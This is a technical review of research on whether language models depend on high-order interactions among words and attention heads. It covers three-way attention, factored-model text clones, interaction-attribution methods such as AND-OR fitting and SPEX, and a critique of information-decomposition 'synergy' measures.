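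The theorem covers one layer and unrestricted triples. If the two partners are always next to each other in the list, two layers with one head each can solve the problem. The first layer stores the sum of each adjacent pair, and the second solves Match2 with those sums. If all three numbers are always close together, one layer is enough. Sanford and colleagues doubt that language contains many unrestricted triples. They suggest that a model can link a subject, verb and object by finding a pair first and then adding the third word, using word order and other clues.

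They conjectured that small transformers with many layers can't solve Match3 either, which remains unproved. In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved a conditional result for a related task, finding three lists of zeros and ones that never all have a 1 in the same place. Many computer scientists assume that this takes roughly N³ steps for N lists. Running a transformer with L layers, H heads per layer and vectors of length m takes roughly N² · L · H · m steps, provided its feed-forward layers take little computation. If the assumption is right, L · H · m must grow almost in proportion to N for the transformer to solve the task.

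### Attention that compares three words

Researchers can also build the three-way comparison in. Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, trained language models with 2-simplicial attention, which scores the current position i against two others at once:

sᵢⱼₖ = Σₗ qᵢₗ kⱼₗ k′ₖₗ

Here q, k and k′ are vectors computed from the words at positions i, j and k, and l runs over their entries. The head turns these scores into weights over pairs of positions, then uses them to average the products of the value vectors at each pair. One such head can solve Match3. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues covers only one-layer networks, although Roy and colleagues describe it as a limit on networks of many layers. The method takes a lot of computation, because a text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs of positions and a billion triples. Roy and colleagues therefore used it in only every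 fourth layer and restricted positions j and k to windows of 512 and 32 tokens.

They compared these models with ordinary transformers of the same size on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming. At 1 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token), three-way attention slightly raised the loss on three tests and barely changed it on the fourth. It lowered the loss by 0.7 to 1.5% at 2 billion parameters and by 0.5 to 2.3% at 3.5 billion. The advantage may grow with size, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

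The windows also ruled out triples spread over a long text. In *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026) removed the windows by using an approximation that lets a word's two partners be anywhere earlier in the text. Their model's loss was 2.32, compared with 2.35 for a similar model without three-way attention. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words that require broad context, rose from 32% to 33%. They trained each model only once, at one size.

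These gains are small for a mechanism that supplies three-way comparisons directly. Ordinary layers probably build most of the useful three-word relations from pairs, or such relations matter little for predicting text. Finding a triple may not require a three-way product. Strassen attention adds three pairwise scores (i with j, j with k, and k with i) and uses the sum to choose j and k together. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves that two such heads can solve Match3.

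### Copies of text with limited interactions

Rende and colleagues used two datasets, WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). On TinyStories, they trained factored models with two, four and six layers, which can represent interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33 respectively. An appendix gives the highest order as n + 1, but this conflicts with their derivation and the orders they report.

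They then used each model to make a copy, which they call a clone. They took 620 passages of 128 tokens from stories that the models had not trained on. At each step they hid one token, let the factored model propose a replacement, and accepted or rejected it by a standard rule that makes passages with better scores more likely. They ran 20 rounds through every passage, or 2,560 steps. As a check, they made clones with 70 rounds, and a transformer's loss on these was very similar to its loss on the 20-round clones. They also made one clone with an ordinary transformer instead of a factored model.

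Finally, they trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-style transformer, which fills in missing words, on the original stories and measured its loss on each clone throughout training. The losses on all the clones were practically the same for about the first 6,000 steps. The loss on the third-order clone hardly changed after about step 10,000, while the loss on the ninth-order clone kept falling until about step 30,000 and then levelled off. The losses on the 33rd-order clone and the clone from the ordinary transformer fell until training ended.

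The pattern was the same on WikiText-103. The losses stayed close together for about 20 passes through the data. After about 60 passes, the losses on the low-order clones levelled off, while the loss on the high-order clone kept falling. A two-layer GPT-Neo model, which predicts the next word as a chatbot does, showed the same pattern on TinyStories, and its loss on the low-order clones stopped improving within 500 steps.

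This supports the claim that high-order interactions between words exist. Text contains structure beyond third order, and apparently beyond ninth order in TinyStories. Ordinary transformers learn to use that structure, mostly after they have learned the low-order structure.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interaction order, because depth changes other things too. A six-layer factored model has more weights than a two-layer one and fits the stories better, so its clone may also reproduce low-order patterns more accurately. Rende and colleagues also normalised the activations to keep training stable. This divides by a quantity that depends on the words, so the limit on the order no longer holds exactly. Every clone also began as real text, and the researchers acknowledge that some correlations may have survived the sampling, which could make a low-order clone more realistic than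 low-order interactions alone would.

No one measured coherence either, although one passage gives an impression of it. The original is about a cat named Max. The third-order version contains "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball" and changes its main character from Timmy to Lily. The ninth-order version is more grammatical in places but also switches names, from Tom to Lily. The ordinary transformer's version makes Max a puppy and keeps the name throughout.

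Consistent names may not require interactions above ninth order, because a purely pairwise rule could raise the probability of any name already in the story. The factored models may have failed to learn such a rule for a reason other than their limited order. To save memory, for example, Rende and colleagues compressed the matrix that relates the 10,000 vocabulary items to one another. A clone's incoherence therefore doesn't show that coherence requires the higher-order interactions it lacks.

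The experiment only measured predictions, so it also can't show which components inside the trained transformer are responsible. As with the stored parity feature, a ninth-order interaction between words could result from a few layers that each combine two stored features. Researchers have to change a particular prompt to measure which of its words act jointly, and they have to intervene inside the model to find those components.

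### Later studies of the order of learning

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar sequences with other measures, but none limited the order of interactions as the clones do. Several used n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions during training with n-gram frequencies. The predictions first resembled those based on short n-grams, then those based on longer ones. This also held for architectures other than transformers, so the sequence is not specific to attention.

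*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured how much context each token needs, defined as the shortest context that gives 90% of the predictive performance of the full text. On average, models learned a token later if it needed more context, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context. *Context Staircase* (2026) predicts a similar progression in the vectors that represent single tokens, and its experiments confirmed the earliest step.

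However, the length of a context is different from the order of an interaction. A pronoun may depend on one name 300 words earlier, which is a pairwise interaction, while three adjacent words can have a third-order interaction. These studies mainly show that models learn to use more context as they train.

Only *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) connects the stages to particular components. In a simplified two-layer transformer, both first-layer heads initially attended equally to all earlier tokens. By the end of training, one of them attended to the token two places back, so the network predicted the next token from the last two. Nobody seems to have traced the later stages in a large language model this way.

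### Feedback through generated text

A model might also write coherently without computing high-order interactions in any single pass, because each word it generates becomes part of its next input. If it happens to name a cat Max, every later prediction can use that name. Similarly, whether a hundred coin flips contain an odd number of heads depends on all of them jointly, but a model can write down after each flip whether the number so far is odd. Each step then combines only the previous answer with the next flip.

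Theory confirms that writing out an intermediate step can make a large difference. *Poly-attention* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) gives the example of a text that states that Sam lives in Toronto and that Toronto is in Canada, then asks which country Sam lives in. To solve this type of problem in general, one layer of standard attention needs almost as many heads as there are facts to look up. A model that writes "Toronto" before answering needs only two simple lookups.

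*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proved a related limit for deeper models. A model with L layers needs vectors whose length grows as a power of the length of the text to apply L functions in sequence in one pass. The paper also describes a task that becomes exponentially easier when a model writes out intermediate steps, though the number of steps can still be large. For a one-layer model, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that the minimum number of steps grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, so four times as many inputs require at least about twice as many steps.

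Writing out steps doesn't always help in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that it lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval, a programming test, by 28.7 percentage points.

Feedback alone can't explain coherence, because the predictor must also be good. A program that chooses each word from only the previous word also feeds its output back, but it soon produces nonsense. Rende and colleagues made all the clones by the same procedure, in which each replacement word becomes context for the next, but the passage from the ordinary transformer was much more coherent than those from the factored models. Feedback also doesn't explain why a model would choose words that suit a rhyme it has not written yet, which is a question about internal planning.

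### Long-range dependence and power laws

Coherence might also come from dependence between distant words, whether or not that dependence is high-order. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2017) measured the mutual information between two characters at different distances in English and French text. It fell roughly in proportion to the distance raised to a fixed negative power (a power law).

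This rules out some simple explanations. Lin and Tegmark proved that mutual information can't fall as a power law in a Markov process, where each symbol depends only on the one before it. It typically falls exponentially, as it does in a typical hidden Markov model, where an unseen state follows the same kind of rule and produces the symbols. Between distances of 10 and 100, mutual information falls by a factor of about 3 million in their example of exponential decay, but by a factor of about 3 in the magnet they plot for comparison, which follows a power law with exponent −1/2.

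Enlarging the memory of a Markov process to 1,000 symbols would require a table of about 10⁶⁰² entries, one for each possible sequence, even with an alphabet of four letters. A model that writes realistic text must therefore use distant context without storing such a table.

Lin and Tegmark showed that a simple grammar can produce power-law dependence between symbols. The grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with several chosen at random according to a rule, and repeats this for each new symbol. The number of replacements back to two symbols' common ancestor grows with the logarithm of the distance between them in the final text, so dependence that falls exponentially with the number of replacements falls as a power law with distance. Each symbol depends directly on only one parent, so long-range dependence doesn't require high-order rules if the description includes the hidden ancestors.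 If it leaves them out, the remaining symbols can show many-way dependence, as Pérez-Reche's point about omitted variables would suggest.

The power law is also a weak measure of coherence. It describes pairs of characters, so it can't confirm or rule out interactions among three or more words. Lin and Tegmark note that most of the long-range information in their French sample seems to come from poems, and most of it in their Wikipedia sample from formatting code.

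Some evidence suggests that coherence and long-range dependence develop together in models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained a text diffusion model, which fills in masked words, on increasing amounts of text. Up to about 70 million training tokens, the words it generated showed no detectable correlation. With more data, the correlations extended across longer distances and the passages stayed coherent for longer. But more data improves many abilities at once, so this doesn't show that the correlations produced the coherence.

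### How far n-gram rules go

Finally, simple rules may be enough for most of the text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compared a language model's predictions with rules based on how often words followed one another in its training data. Some rules used all of the last few words, and others ignored some of them. For each prediction, the study selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. In stories the model had not trained on, its top prediction matched the selected rule's for an average of 78% of tokens.

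That figure is high, but each rule was chosen after the model's prediction was known, and the paper stresses that the rules are descriptions rather than explanations. Something else would have to decide which rule to apply at each word, and that choice could depend on the whole story. The 22% of mismatches could also matter disproportionately, since one wrong name can make a story incoherent.

A match with an n-gram rule does not mean that the interactions were low-order, because a table of what follows each pair of words can contain any relation between those words, including XOR. Where the model's first choice agrees with the rule's, a few recent words would have been enough to make that choice, but the match does not show whether those words affected the model's choice separately or together.

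## How many words of a prompt act together in one answer?

Researchers can test whether words affect a prediction separately or together by hiding some of them and seeing how the prediction changes. Ten words have 1,024 subsets, which is few enough to test them all. Möbius inversion then converts the results into an interaction coefficient for every group of words. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have analysed many language models this way and found that a few dozen groups usually reproduce the prediction. This is the strongest evidence so far against the dependence claim, because if so few groups are enough, a large number of high-order interactions would seem largely unnecessary.

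### Fitting AND and OR terms

The researcher hides a word by replacing its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, with a neutral vector. The output is usually the log-odds of a particular next token.

Suppose a model rates how positive the sentence "Her delightful acting never fails to impress" is, and a researcher hides every combination of "delightful", "never" and "fails", leaving the other words in place. The table gives invented scores for each group of these words left visible, relative to the version with all three hidden. A group's coefficient is its score minus the coefficients of all its subgroups.

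| Words shown | Score | Coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|
| delightful | 2 | 2 |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| delightful, never | 1 | 0 |
| delightful, fails | 0 | 0 |
| never, fails | 1 | 4 |
| all three | 3 | 0 |

An AND term counts only when every word in its group is visible. "Never" and "fails" each lower the score, but together they raise it by 1, so the coefficient of their AND term is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The coefficient for all three words is zero, because "delightful" adds 2 whichever other words are visible. Four terms are therefore enough to describe the score, and none is above second order.

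AND terms are a clumsy way to write some relations. A review might contain "boring", "dull" and "disappointing", where any one of them lowers the score by 1 and the others add nothing. This takes seven AND terms: −1 for each word, +1 for each pair and −1 for all three. A single OR term, which counts when at least one of its words is visible, does the same job. Zhang's team therefore fits a sum of both:

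h = Σ a(S) · [every word in S is visible] + Σ o(S) · [at least one word in S is visible]

where S runs over the groups of words, and a(S) and o(S) are their coefficients. The order of an OR term is also its number of words, so a third-order term may just mean three interchangeable words.

Ten words allow about 2,000 terms for only 1,024 outputs, so many sets of coefficients fit equally well. The fitting program picks the set with the smallest total absolute value that stays within a small error, which pushes most coefficients towards zero. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) presents the procedure as a way to increase sparsity. The informative result is how few terms the fit needs, because with all the terms, Möbius inversion can reproduce any list of 1,024 numbers, even random ones.

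### Results for language models

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, took 100 sentences on subjects such as monetary policy and public health, and chose ten meaningful words or phrases from each by hand. They tested open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi families, with half a billion to about 14 billion parameters. An average of 10 to 79 terms had a noticeable effect, depending on the model, though this range also covers the study's image and point-cloud networks. A formula with only the 100 largest terms reproduced about 99.7% of the variation in output across the masked inputs (R² of about 0.997). The number of noticeable terms hardly changed with model size. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same sparsity in a check on 20 samples for each combination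 of model and dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two pairs of models on the same prompts, and counted an interaction as shared if both models in a pair had it with the same sign. The models agreed most on single words and pairs of words. There were too few interactions of orders 8 to 10 to draw a conclusion about them.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, extended the comparison to pairs drawn from 16 open models, from the early BERT-large to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using 20 samples of financial text and 20 from Wikipedia. A model typically shared 2 to 22 interactions with the other model in its pair and had 58 to 78 that the other lacked. The shared interactions involved fewer words and had stronger effects on average. Among the more advanced models, they made up 61 to 77% of the prediction score.

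That percentage measures only what remains after positive and negative effects cancel. The unshared interactions cancelled heavily, and Lou and colleagues suggest that they behave like noise. But heavy cancellation alone is not a good reason to dismiss these interactions, which tend to be the high-order ones. In the example above, the −1 and −2 of "never" and "fails" cancel most of the pair's +4, and this is how the formula represents a double negative.

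### Low order and generalisation in image networks

Zhang and colleagues also found that simple interactions generalise better, but this result comes from an image network. They trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and called an interaction generalisable if both copies learned it. More than 70% of the first-order effect was generalisable, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. Middle- and high-order interactions grew stronger once the network began to overfit, learning details that don't carry over to new images.

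In two other networks, the same interactions recurred across inputs. A list of 100 common interactions covered 83% of the interactions in a network that detects glasses in photos of faces. For PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes, such a list covered 69% of the interactions on models of motorbikes.

Text may well be different. The transformers that Rende and colleagues studied kept improving on high-order clones of unfamiliar stories until late in training, so at least some of the high-order structure they learned helped with new text.

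### Two conditions that lead to sparsity

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that a network has few interactions if three assumptions hold. No interaction can involve more than some maximum number of words, the network's average output must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and that output must not fall too quickly as words are hidden. The first assumption was mild in their test because they set the maximum at nine for ten words. The second held for 85 to 90% of the sentences in three older language models. For these models, the proof allowed about 180 to 290 interactions on average, and the researchers found about 30 to 50.

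Zhang and colleagues have since reduced the assumptions to two. Let v̄(k) be the average output over all versions of a prompt that show exactly k of the n chosen words. Monotonicity requires v̄(k) to rise with k. Smoothness requires

|v̄(k + 2) − 2v̄(k + 1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C, so that the average benefit of one more word never changes abruptly.

These conditions limit the number of interactions because the averages depend only on the total of all the coefficients at each order. If the averages follow a smooth, rising curve, modest totals can reproduce it. Let M be the smallest combined size of those totals that does so, and let η be the share of the effects that survives cancellation within each order. The effects then have a combined size of M/η before cancellation. A noticeable interaction has a size of at least ε, so there can be no more than

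M / (ηε)

of them. If M were 2, η were 0.4 and ε were 0.02, for example, the limit would be 250.

The weak point in the argument for sparsity is η. Interactions of +5 and −5 at the same order cancel in the averages, so the two conditions alone can't rule out many strong interactions that offset each other. Zhang and colleagues measured η instead of deriving it from theory. It averaged 0.376 for language models and was above 0.1 in more than 96% of samples. The argument therefore depends partly on the same kind of ten-word experiment that it is supposed to explain.

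Some rules break the conditions altogether. Under a parity rule, for example, the output can jump up and down with each additional word. Ren and colleagues list parity among the cases where interactions are not sparse, but say it is not typical of classification. Text does contain parity problems, such as the earlier example of open quotation marks, but they are probably a small part of what a language model has to do.

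Sparsity also doesn't imply low order, since an interaction among five words counts as one interaction, just as one between two words does. However, Ren and colleagues found that the highest-order interactions in the three language models they studied were usually close to zero.

### Reaching a thousand inputs

A text of 1,000 words has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so no one can test them all. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed SPEX, a method that needs about 43,000 runs of the model for a text of 1,000 to 2,000 words. It writes the output as a sum of parity terms instead of AND and OR terms. A parity term adds its coefficient when the number of hidden words in its group is even and subtracts it when the number is odd. Small errors in the outputs stay small in this representation, called a Fourier transform, whereas Möbius inversion can amplify them.

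SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into 256 sums, and does this three times with different random groupings, so that most large coefficients end up in at least one sum with no other large coefficient. It then repeats the measurements with certain words switched between hidden and visible. Each switch changes the sign of a coefficient if the coefficient's group of words contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover damaged messages, so a decoder can find the right group even when the outputs are noisy.

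Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with additive formulas and with formulas that allow interactions up to a fixed order. They had DistilBERT, a small model, rate film reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answer questions from DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The inputs were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences. The table gives R² on random masks.

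| Task and number of inputs | Additive | Up to pairs | Up to threes | Up to fours | SPEX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews, 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

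Additive attribution falls well short in every case. Pairs are nearly enough to explain the rating of a short film review. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts, allowing groups of three raises R² from 0.63 to 0.77, and allowing groups of four raises it to 0.84. In one HotpotQA text of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found joined exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. This is some of the best evidence that a useful ability depends on third-order interactions, at least when sentences are the units.

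A pairwise formula can have a high R² even when the output depends on three words together. Suppose the output is 1 only when three particular words are all visible, and each word is independently visible half the time. The best additive formula has an R² of 3/7, or about 0.43, and the best pairwise formula has an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86.

High-order interactions can also contribute to a model's errors. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model answered "false" 92% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and two uses of "trolley" that pushed the model towards this answer. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle.

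For the longest reviews, SPEX used only about 82 terms on average, but it left 29% of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part could come from many weak interactions, interactions within large groups, or estimation errors. Kang and colleagues set up SPEX for groups of up to about five inputs and acknowledge that it can fail when interactions are not sparse. These short formulas for long texts are therefore weaker evidence of sparsity than the near-perfect fits to ten words.

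In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs to about a tenth. They train a large set of decision trees to predict the model's output from which words are visible, then calculate the parity terms from the trees. A tree that branches on "never" and then on "fails" directly represents the interaction between the two words. The formulas were about 15 to 25% more accurate than additive ones, and around 200 terms were enough for film reviews and for matching images with captions. The method also works on attention heads.

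The trees do well because high-order terms usually come with lower-order ones. When a group had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one of its members did too. Butler and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy in how models combine their inputs, but writing any function in parity terms can produce some of this hierarchy automatically. For example, an AND of three words always has coefficients of equal size for the three words together, each pair and each single word. The trees did worse on artificial functions that lacked such a hierarchy.

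### How stable the terms are

A close fit does not establish which words act together, because many different formulas can apparently reproduce the same predictions. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) fitted the same BERT model twice on the same sentence, with different starting values for the fitting program. The two sets of 100 largest AND and OR terms overlapped by only 21%. Chen and colleagues, who belong to Zhang's team, respond by analysing several models at once and favouring the interactions they share. This gives more consistent results, but it could leave out high-order interactions that only one of the models uses.

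Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* by making trivial changes to the layout of multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, 60 to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Across the experiments, high-order interactions changed most.

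One question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. A fourth-order interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" dropped from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The right answer may have depended on that interaction, which links the words that matter, but many other interactions changed at the same time, so this example can't show whether it did. More often, most interactions change and the answer stays the same, which suggests that answers seldom depend on any particular interaction.

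### What ten words leave out

Ten words form 120 groups of three, while a prompt of 500 words forms more than 20 million. A fixed background causes a less obvious problem because it lowers the measured order of interactions. If the researcher in the first example had left "never" visible throughout, "fails" would have raised the score by 2 on its own, and the interaction between the two words would have looked like a first-order effect. Treating a phrase as one unit also lowers the measured order, and Zhang's team does both.

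Lou and colleagues reply that a few meaningful words are often enough to estimate how interactions are distributed, and they point to SPEX and ProxySPEX for longer inputs. Ren and colleagues argue that very high orders are implausible because an interaction among 100 words would disappear if any one of them were missing, and they regard such an elaborate pattern as overfitted. This is a reasonable argument against groups of 100 words, but it does not apply to a large number of interactions among three to six words spread over several pages. An analysis of ten chosen words would miss most of those interactions.

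Masked text is also unnatural. When each word is hidden half the time, a group of five words is fully visible in only one version out of 32. R² therefore mostly measures how well a formula predicts the model's response to damaged text, and a formula can score well while missing an interaction that matters in the intact prompt. Ren and colleagues defend masking by arguing that networks often have to classify partly hidden inputs, and that averages over many masks are stable. Their argument is convincing for a photograph of a dog behind a fence, but less so for a sentence in which neutral vectors have replaced half the important words.

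None of these experiments measured coherence. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern a single next token and may not carry over to multi-step reasoning or long texts.

We would learn little about how a model's internal parts interact even from a complete list of interactions between words. Zhang and colleagues attribute their interactions to the network as a whole, and they concede that the formula is "not fully equivalent to the true function". Suppose two attention heads both copy the name "Max" from earlier in a story, and either head is enough to make the model repeat it. The name then has a first-order effect on the next word, but the two heads have a second-order interaction.

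## Do attention heads carry information that appears only jointly?

Attention heads can be synergistic, meaning that together they carry information that neither carries alone. Two heads that both copy the name "Max" are instead redundant. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) searched several families of language models for synergistic heads and concluded that the middle layers form a "synergistic core" on which performance depends. This would be good evidence for the dependence claim, at least for pairs of heads, but it relies on a measure that can indicate synergy between unrelated heads.

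### From activity to a synergy rank

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used 60 prompts, ten from each of six categories. The easiest were requests to correct grammar ("He go to school every day"), and the hardest included requests to write a dialogue in which one character comforts another. Each model generated 100 tokens for each prompt. At each token, the researchers recorded one number per head, the length of the head's output vector.

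They then took the heads two at a time and calculated how much a pair's activity at one token reveals about its activity at the next:

I( X₁(t), X₂(t) ; X₁(t+1), X₂(t+1) )

Here X₁(t) and X₂(t) are the two heads' activities at token t. Partial information decomposition would divide this information into redundant, synergistic and two unique parts. The researchers used integrated information decomposition, which makes that division at both the present token and the next, giving 4 × 4 = 16 parts. One part, for example, is information that only the two heads together carry at the present token but that the first head alone carries at the next. The researchers kept two of the 16 parts, the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both.

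For each head, they averaged both quantities over prompts and over all pairs that include it. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, where 100 is the highest rank, a head ranked 90 for synergy and 20 for redundancy would score 70.

The average score was low in the early and late layers and high in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured experts (small networks that a layer chooses between for each token) instead of heads. They also tested copies of Pythia-1B saved at different points in its training. The pattern was absent at first and developed gradually, so the transformer architecture doesn't produce it without training.

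In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to models solving ten school mathematics problems. In all five models, the most synergistic heads were away from the outermost layers. Synergy peaked fairly early in Qwen3-4B, and the peak was broad in Qwen3-14B. Synergistic and redundant heads alternated in Llama-3.1-8B, and the pattern in Gemma 3 12B was noisy.

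These scores are based on ranks, which only compare a head with others in the same model, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1. The curves therefore can't show how large the difference between layers is, or whether synergy exceeds redundancy anywhere.

### Unconnected heads can look synergistic

The length of a head's output vector doesn't indicate its direction, which determines what the head contributes. The vector might have the same length whether the head is copying "Max" or "Lily". Two heads could jointly identify a character without affecting the lengths of their outputs, and those lengths could rise together at the end of every sentence even if the heads carried unrelated information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the length is a simplification. They also left the feed-forward layers out of their analysis.

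Measuring only pairs is another limit, because it misses joint quantities such as the parity of three coin flips, which you can't infer from any two of the flips. Riedl and Rosas say this pairwise approach cannot detect high-order structure, although Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic-core study.

The definition of redundancy causes a more serious problem. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study used minimum mutual information, which sets the redundancy of two sources equal to whichever source's information about the target is smaller:

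R = min( I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) )

The study itself gives Williams and Beer's older definition. Both definitions compare how much information the sources provide, not whether it is the same information. Suppose the target is a list of two independent coin flips. Each flip provides 1 bit, and together they provide 2. Both definitions count 1 bit as redundant, although the flips have nothing in common. The equations for two sources then give a synergy of 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit, even though the target only lists the flips.

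Two unconnected heads can also appear synergistic. Suppose each head's activity gives 0.3 bits of information about its own activity at the next token and none about the other's. With minimum mutual information, the formulas that Zhang, Shen and colleagues give for the 16-part method yield zero persistent redundancy and 0.6 bits of persistent synergy. If the two heads always had identical activity, the redundancy would be 0.3 bits and the synergy zero. A high score could therefore mean only that a head's activity is steady from token to token and unlike that of other heads. Training might produce the synergistic core by making the middle heads more different from one another.

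Other definitions avoid this error. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses one by Bertschinger and colleagues. Under that definition, each flip in the list would be unique information and there would be no synergy. Riedl and Rosas warn that minimum mutual information can show redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They recommend checking any method on simple cases with known answers and comparing its results on the real data with those on shuffled data, in which each series keeps its own pattern over time but no longer lines up with the others. Two unconnected heads would score about the same before and after shuffling. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such comparison, so we can't tell how much of the synergy they measured would remain after one.

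### Removing the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the heads with high scores matter more. They removed heads (experts, in DeepSeek) one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. Both versions received the same text at every step, so early differences in wording could not accumulate. In all four models, removing the most synergistic parts first changed the predictions more than removing parts in random order, which they repeated five times.

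In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads. Accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell much further than with noise in randomly chosen heads. Noise in the most redundant heads did the least damage. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found the same order of damage when they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B.

Neither study describes a control for layer. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while random heads come from all over the network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of synergy from other effects of being in the middle. Zhang, Shen and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which removes the most obvious difference but not the rest. They also gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule in different words, and trained a simple classifier to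 recognise the rule from what one layer added to the residual stream. A classifier trained on one set of words worked best on the other set when it used the middle layers. Damage to those layers might therefore reduce accuracy because they store abstract rules, whether or not their heads are synergistic.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that several earlier studies found that deleting middle layers does little damage. If middle heads are usually dispensable, it's more impressive that removing the synergistic ones does so much. They suggest that the earlier studies used tasks that don't require much integration of information. But their own removal test also included simple grammar corrections, and they don't report whether those prompts were less affected.

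The missing control, removing an equal number of other heads from each of the same layers, is easy to add. *Thought Anchors* (2025) included it when measuring the damage from removing a chosen group of heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports a similar comparison for five heads that GPT-2 small uses to repeat a sequence of words, four of them in the first two layers. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.051 for other heads in the same layers and 0.029 for heads chosen at random from the whole model, so layer explained little of the effect.

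Such controls can also overturn a result. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) used 12 scoring methods to choose heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, then tested each set of 100 heads in two ways. When they forced the heads to attend to a particular region, none of the 12 sets changed the answer more reliably than random sets from the same layers. When they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all, two of the sets did far more damage than any of 250 random sets matched by layer. In the first test, single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, while most of the chosen sets scored between −0.1 and +0.2. Because random sets can vary this much, the five random orders that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used are still few, though better than one.

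Even with a perfect control, these tests would show only that the heads are important, not that they act jointly. A head whose activity resembles no other head's may perform a function that no other head performs. Removing it would then hurt the model's performance even if the model simply added its output to those of the other heads. Neither study calculated the interaction coefficients that would test for joint action.

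### Training half of the heads

The fine-tuning experiment is more unusual because it involves trying to improve a model instead of damaging it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, either the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and separately supervised training, which teaches it to imitate worked solutions. They trained the model five times in each condition and tested it on MATH.

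With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half of the heads gave the highest accuracy, with an effect size of about 1.4 compared with random heads and about 5.0 compared with redundant heads. With supervised training, the three groups did not differ significantly.

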